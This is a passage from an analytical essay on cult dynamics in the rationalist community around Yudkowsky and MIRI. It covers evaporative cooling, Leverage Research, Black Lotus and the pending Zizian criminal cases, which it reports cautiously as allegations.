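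Superhuman AI was an obvious candidate for such a spiral. In *Cultish Countercultishness*, Yudkowsky mentions the danger of turning it into a "Super Happy Agent", a being defined mainly by agreeing with any nice thing people say about it. In 2007 nobody could test what a future machine would do, so an enthusiast could keep claiming new benefits without being proved wrong.

His remedies were mostly mental exercises. He advised readers to split a great idea into separate claims, demand evidence for each, and think about how a benefit would actually come about. He told them not to keep going over the favourable evidence. He also told them not to force themselves to admire an idea less, or search for faults until they felt gloomy enough, and the same view was behind his 2009 complaint about people who distrust all praise.

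For the last stage, when members treat criticism as a crime, Yudkowsky offered a rule with no exceptions, which was to answer a bad argument with a better one and never with violence. Outsiders can more easily check whether people follow this rule than whether they do the private exercises.

### When the doubters leave

Yudkowsky took another part of his theory from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologist Leon Festinger and two colleagues. Observers had secretly joined a small American group that expected a great flood in December 1954 and hoped a flying saucer would rescue the believers. According to the book, when neither arrived, some members became more committed and started seeking converts. Festinger attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. People who had given up jobs and possessions found it easier to explain the failure away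 than to admit they had been wrong.

Yudkowsky noticed that one member had walked out as soon as the saucer failed to land. He suspected that the first people to leave are usually the doubters, who had been restraining the others. He called this evaporative cooling, because a hot drink cools partly by losing its fastest molecules as vapour, which lowers the average speed of the rest.

Suppose a group has ten members, one at each level of conviction from 1 to 10, for an average of 5.5. If a prophecy fails and the three least convinced members leave, the remaining seven range from 4 to 10 and average 7, so the group has become more fanatical although none of them has changed their mind.

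The average can rise even if the failure weakens everyone's belief. If each of the ten loses one point, the scores run from 0 to 9 and average 4.5. When the lowest three leave, the rest average 6, which is higher than before the failure. An observer who saw only the group's average would conclude that the failure had strengthened its faith, even though every member believed less. To distinguish this from cognitive dissonance, a researcher would have to track the same people before and after the failure. Under either explanation, the remaining members then hear fewer objections, which may make their beliefs more extreme.

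Festinger's group has since become a poor example. In 2025 the researcher Thomas Kelly used newly opened archives to argue that its leader had recanted, that the group had soon broken up, and that the undercover observers had influenced events. The arithmetic does not depend on that group, but it applies only where doubters leave first, and one man's departure in 1954 is little evidence of how often that happens.

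Yudkowsky had seen a milder case on a transhumanist mailing list, where a few left-wing members insulted every libertarian. Most of the libertarians left or stopped posting, and the list moved to the left. He concluded that groups should tolerate dissenters and wait to expel anyone until well after it seems justified.

He also applied the idea to Ayn Rand. In 1968 Rand broke with Nathaniel Branden, her chief lieutenant and former lover, and many of her followers left with him. Yudkowsky thought those who stayed believed in her most, which might explain why her movement reportedly became more rigid.

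In another essay he used Rand as a warning to teachers of rationality. The sceptic Michael Shermer had called her circle the unlikeliest cult in history, because its members prized reason and independence. Yudkowsky thought this needed no special explanation, since praising reason had never protected any group from becoming a cult. He blamed Rand for treating her philosophy as finished. Students in a science surpass their teachers, but her followers could only defend what she had written. By 2012 one Less Wrong user was making a similar complaint about people who studied the "scrolls" Yudkowsky had left behind.

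### "This isn't a cult, is it?"

*Cultish Countercultishness* is about people who nervously ask whether a group is a cult. Yudkowsky found the question annoying for seven reasons, the last of which was the time it takes to explain the other six.

One reason is that such people want reassurance. They read that cults use sleep deprivation, notice that their own group doesn't, and feel relieved. Once they decide that the group is not a cult, they stop resisting its ordinary faults and may not even want to notice them.

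Yudkowsky also suspected that most people who ask are afraid of looking odd, not of being wrong or coming to harm. He compared them to the volunteers in Solomon Asch's experiments, who had to say which of several lines matched another after a roomful of actors all gave the same wrong answer. Many volunteers went along with the actors at least some of the time. He wrote that people ask whether cryonics is a cult but not whether a political rally is one, although rallies are full of hostility to the other side. He granted that it is sensible to ask for more evidence for a strange belief. But the fear of standing alone also helps real cults, because it keeps members from leaving once everyone around them believes.

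Yudkowsky advised people to look at how a group reasons and how it treats its members. He held that there is never a good reason to deprive people of sleep or threaten dissenters with a beating, so anyone who sees a group do these things should stay out, whether or not they call it a cult. Odd beliefs and lofty goals, in his view, only make trouble more likely. He also considered cultishness a trait of groups more than of ideas, so a cultish group's beliefs could still be true.

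This is a good answer to critics who started from the institute's strangeness. It is much less helpful about harms that fall between healthy disagreement and beatings, such as when a member feels too guilty to take a holiday or gives up an important relationship. A newcomer also can't see much of how a group treats its members. Yudkowsky thought people could tell "at a glance" that the Singularity's supporters were not a full-blown cult, but people could not have learned much at a glance about some of the groups that came later.

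### Did knowing the theory help?

Yudkowsky saw that a guru who wanted to keep his followers would also write a clever essay on why they were not in a cult, and that nervous readers would be eager to accept it. He felt that however he answered, he was giving people the comfort he had told them not to seek.

The essays did reassure people. Some guests of the institute mentioned them as a point in its favour, and a newcomer in 2012 lost the impression of a cult while reading the site's essays. They also had some practical effect, since people at the institute's house were trying not to assume that Yudkowsky was right. Less Wrong's members later reread the whole series, and *[SEQ RERUN] Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult* reprints their wiki's summary, which warns that basing a group on rationality is not enough to keep it from becoming a cult.

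The best evidence that knowing the theory is not enough is Yudkowsky's own behaviour in July 2010. Nobody knew the theory better, and its firmest rule was to answer bad arguments with better ones. Deleting a post is not violence, but when he deleted Roko's, he also removed other people's refutations of it, which were the better arguments the rule called for.

Yudkowsky wrote that telling people how to think is "an inherently dangerous business". If he was right, his own community, which taught thousands of people a new way to reason and told them that the world was at stake, should eventually have produced some cultish groups, whatever he intended.

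### What the institute changed in 2012 and 2013

After Muehlhauser took over the management in late 2011, the institute gave up several activities to concentrate on the mathematics of safe AI. In 2012 it moved its courses in reasoning to a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). In December it sold the Singularity Summit to Singularity University, and the next month, as part of the deal, it gave up its own name, which was confusingly similar to the university's.

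The new management answered part of the cult charge, because someone other than the founder now controlled the budget and hiring. It also answered Karnofsky's complaint about competence. But Yudkowsky remained the chief theorist, and no manager could easily overrule him about AI.

The founding of CFAR partly answered the 2012 complaint about students who ended up giving money to their teacher's organisation, because one organisation now taught and another asked for donations to AI research. However, the two remained close, and in December 2016 CFAR announced that it would direct its teaching towards reducing the risk from AI. CFAR was at least open about this, but the change undid much of the separation.

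Changing the name removed a word that reminded people of the Rapture, but it did not rebut the charge of cultishness. By Yudkowsky's own theory, selling the Summit may have made the institute more prone to becoming a cult. The conference had attracted hype and Kurzweil's admirers, but it had also put sceptics, such as Douglas Hofstadter in 2006, in front of the institute's supporters. A small research group that talks mostly to specialists who share its fears hears fewer objections.

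In 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep much of its new research private by default. It feared that publishing some results might help people build dangerous AI sooner. That reason is coherent, but Yudkowsky had told people to check how a group reasons, and secrecy keeps outsiders from doing so.

### Leverage Research and the accounts of 2021

In October 2021 Zoe Curzi published a long account of her time as a member of Leverage Research, the nonprofit whose plan for an optimal world Sam Frank had described. Curzi wrote that the plan relied on young staff transforming themselves into people with the abilities of an Elon Musk. To do this, they spent hours examining one another's minds, often with a superior in charge. She said the experience left her with lasting psychological harm.

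Ozy Brennan, a writer from the rationalist community that grew up around Less Wrong, later interviewed people from Leverage for the essay on rationalist cults that Asterisk published in August 2025. Leverage had a "Connection Theory" that was supposed to explain how a person's goals and beliefs fit together. Members drew diagrams of their minds and practised "belief reporting", in which they resolved to tell the truth and then said what they really believed. Someone briefly annoyed with a partner might report not loving them and end the relationship.

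When the theory proved incomplete, some researchers tried bodywork and came to think that mental processes could pass between people through subconscious signals. They called these processes "demons", at first as a metaphor. Later, many took the occult seriously enough that deciding whose turn it was to buy groceries meant working around other people's beliefs about magic. The organisation then split into factions that fought each other with rituals.

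The people Brennan interviewed said that no single person was to blame. In the worst research groups, "everyone was a victim and everyone was a perpetrator", while a group developing a cryptocurrency stayed fairly normal. This fits Yudkowsky's idea that groups can go wrong without an evil guru. It fits less well with his emphasis on admiration for an idea, because many members seem to have been driven as much by fear and shame about their own minds.

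A few days after Curzi's account appeared, Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, compared her own experience with it. She described secrecy about research, fear that AI would soon kill everyone, and fear that her own mistakes could contribute to this. She wrote that she had a psychotic breakdown in 2017. Her account is more relevant to the institute than anything about Leverage because she had worked there.

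Others disputed her explanation. Scott Alexander thought a separate circle around Vassar, the former president, had much more to do with it than MIRI did, and later noted that Vassar disagreed. Some former MIRI employees remembered it differently. One person's account can't establish what caused a breakdown, and people become seriously ill in all kinds of workplaces. But the institute had chosen the secrecy she described and believed in the enormous stakes, and it could have considered how these pressures affected staff even if they made nobody ill.

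### The Zizians and the courts

The "Zizians" are a loose group around Jack LaSota, a blogger who goes by "Ziz". According to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Member of cultlike Zizians group charged in the killings of her parents* (2026), an Associated Press report, they appear to share radical beliefs about veganism, animal rights, gender identity and AI. LaSota's lawyers say she rejects the name and denies that she and her friends have formed a cult.

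WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* describes six deaths that the authorities have linked to the group. In 2022, members allegedly attacked Curtis Lind, a landlord in California, and a member named Emma Borhanian died during the attack. On December 31 of that year, Richard and Rita Zajko were shot dead at their home in Pennsylvania. Lind was killed in January 2025, and days later border agent David Maland and group member Felix Bauckholt died in a shooting in Vermont.

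The table gives each defendant's position in the latest reports, none of which mentions a conviction for a killing.

| Defendant | Accusation | Position | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack LaSota | Possessing a gun as a fugitive, and trespassing, gun and drug offences in Maryland | Pleaded not guilty, and will represent herself in the federal gun case | ABC7 Los Angeles, June 2026, and a Maryland report from November 2026 |
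| Michelle Zajko | Murdering her parents, supplying a gun used in Vermont, and the Maryland offences | Denies killing her parents, and pleaded not guilty in Maryland | ABC7 Los Angeles, June 2026 |
| Daniel Blank | The Maryland offences | Pleaded not guilty | ABC7 Los Angeles, June 2026 |
| Teresa Youngblut | Murdering Maland and assaulting two other agents | Pleaded not guilty, and could face the death penalty | A Vermont report from July 2026 |
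| Suri Dao | The 2022 attack on Lind | Lawyer says Dao is not guilty; case suspended for competency hearings | WHYY, February 2026 |
| Alexander Leatham | The 2022 attack on Lind | Awaiting trial after several postponements | WHYY, February 2026 |
| Maximilian Snyder | Killing Lind | Awaiting trial | WHYY, February 2026 |

The Maryland report is Fenton's *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (2026). Earlier in the year, LaSota's lawyer had told the judge there was reason to think LaSota was mentally incompetent to stand trial, and the judge ordered an evaluation, AP reported. None of the charges against her in these reports is for killing anyone. In February, Scolforo and Whittle (2026) reported that one member of the group had left jail in Maryland on bail.

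The prosecutor charged Zajko with her parents' murder in June 2026, more than three years after they died. In WHYY's *Delco DA charges woman allegedly tied to extremist Zizian group with murder*, he admits he has no "smoking gun". He relies on shell casings that matched some found in her Vermont backyard, on text messages, and on a neighbour's video in which someone getting out of a car says "Mom". He also says she did not act alone but that he doesn't know who helped her. Zajko has suggested that her father may have killed her mother and then himself.

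The facts of the Vermont shooting are also in dispute. Federal investigators say Youngblut fired at Maland without warning during a traffic stop. Her lawyer says agents forcibly ordered her and Bauckholt out of the car before the shooting, according to Vermont Business Magazine's *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence in border patrol agent* (2026). He complains that after 18 months prosecutors have shown him little of their evidence, and he wants a court order to stop officers from deleting what is on their phones.

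### Brennan's explanation

Brennan interviewed ten people who had been associated with groups of this kind, and counts perhaps half a dozen such groups in the community's history. The interviewees included former partners of Brennan's and the father of Brennan's child's best friend. They were probably franker with Brennan than they would have been with a stranger, but these ties may also have made Brennan kinder to the community.

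The explanation starts with the Sequences, which Brennan thinks implicitly promise that anybody who learns the art of thinking can become brilliant and happy and join a small elite that shapes the future. The promise is false, and it appeals most to people with serious problems, who may have little money and nowhere else to live. When they arrive, they find ordinary people who know some statistics. Some newcomers then look for an authority who will keep the promise. Yudkowsky did not seek that role. According to the essay, he has stayed away from community-building and surrounds himself with people who disagree with him.

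The case of Mike Blume shows that vulnerability and belief are not enough to explain the outcome. Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined Benton House, the first rationalist group house. He got out of bed by telling himself that the whole future depended on his learning to program. He learned, got better and found work as a programmer. He now gives to charities for AI safety and global health.

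Brennan thinks the healthy and unhealthy groups differed largely in what people did all day. The healthy groups wrote papers, learned to drive or built things, so they found out when they had failed. The unhealthy ones talked about their own members' psychology, sometimes for ten hours at a time. CFAR also worked on people's minds, but it mostly tried its techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour each and dropped those that didn't seem to help.

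Isolation made matters worse. Leverage's researchers lived together, dated one another and kept their work secret even from other research groups. The leader of Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival, was more deliberate. When a follower objected to his behaviour, he consulted several others and sent whichever one agreed with him to talk to the objector. If each follower has a one-in-four chance of taking his side, the chance that at least one of four will do so is 1 − (¾)⁴, or about 68%. With ten followers it is 94%. The objector hears a friend's sincere opinion without knowing how many others thought the leader was wrong.

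This part of the essay improves on Yudkowsky's 2007 theory, whose remedies mostly concern how a person should think. Brennan advises people to keep their work, housing and therapy separate, to have friends outside the community, and to check important claims with someone they didn't meet through the group. A frightened or exhausted person can't easily examine each claim on its merits, but can still go home to a flat the group doesn't own.

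Most of the interviewees insisted that the beliefs themselves did harm and were not just excuses for control. Taylor told Brennan that rationalists distrust ordinary experts but that some cannot form good conclusions alone. "They do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities," she said. This exposes a gap in Yudkowsky's advice to look at a group's reasoning for yourself, because someone who learned to reason from the group can judge it only by the group's own standard.

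One interviewee doubted that there was anything to explain, and suggested that rationalists are only more "interestingly dysfunctional" than other people. Half a dozen abusive groups in a community of thousands is troubling, but nobody has counted how many come out of other communities of a similar size, such as yoga schools or start-ups, so the interviewee could be right.

### How much of this reflects on the institute?

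The institute did not run Leverage, Black Lotus or the Zizians, and the worst events happened years after it had changed its name to MIRI. The Zizians were opponents of the institute rather than followers, and it had reason to fear them. In November 2019 police arrested LaSota and three others at a protest outside a CFAR gathering in northern California. The protesters accused CFAR and MIRI of betraying their principles and mistreating transgender women, among other things.

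But the protesters had taken some of their ideas from the institution they were picketing. Brennan blames the violence mainly on an obscure version of decision theory in which you should always escalate when threatened. Brennan treats it as settled that members stabbed the landlord and had a shoot-out with officers, though the defendants have not yet stood trial. Even so, Brennan reports that members had been arguing for this theory for years.

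Escalating in response to threats resembles Yudkowsky's answer to the basilisk, that a rational agent ignores blackmail. But escalating can get people killed, while ignoring a threat does the other side no harm. A policy of escalating also deters only people who know about it, and a landlord who wants his rent or an officer who stops a car doesn't know what decision theory you follow. Yudkowsky's reasoning doesn't lead to violence, but it gave people already inclined to see threats everywhere an impressive vocabulary for describing them.

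Yudkowsky's account of group dynamics only partly explains the Zizians. The members cut themselves off from old friends, and Brennan knows of no former members who could describe the group from the inside, so few moderate voices can have remained. But Snyder seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog. If he did kill Lind, he did it without a group around him to praise the idea or drive out doubters.

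Brennan also recommends that the community talk more about "ethical injunctions", which are rules against doing certain things, such as murder, even if you have an excellent argument for doing them. Yudkowsky had written about these in 2008, and the reason for them is partly arithmetical. Suppose a terrible act is justified in one case in 1,000, and a clever person always recognises such a case but wrongly persuades themselves in one in every 100 of the others. In 100,000 cases, they will be convinced that the act is justified about 1,100 times and be right only 100 times, or about one time in eleven. People who are better at constructing arguments may be wrong in this way more often, so training in argument makes the rule more necessary.
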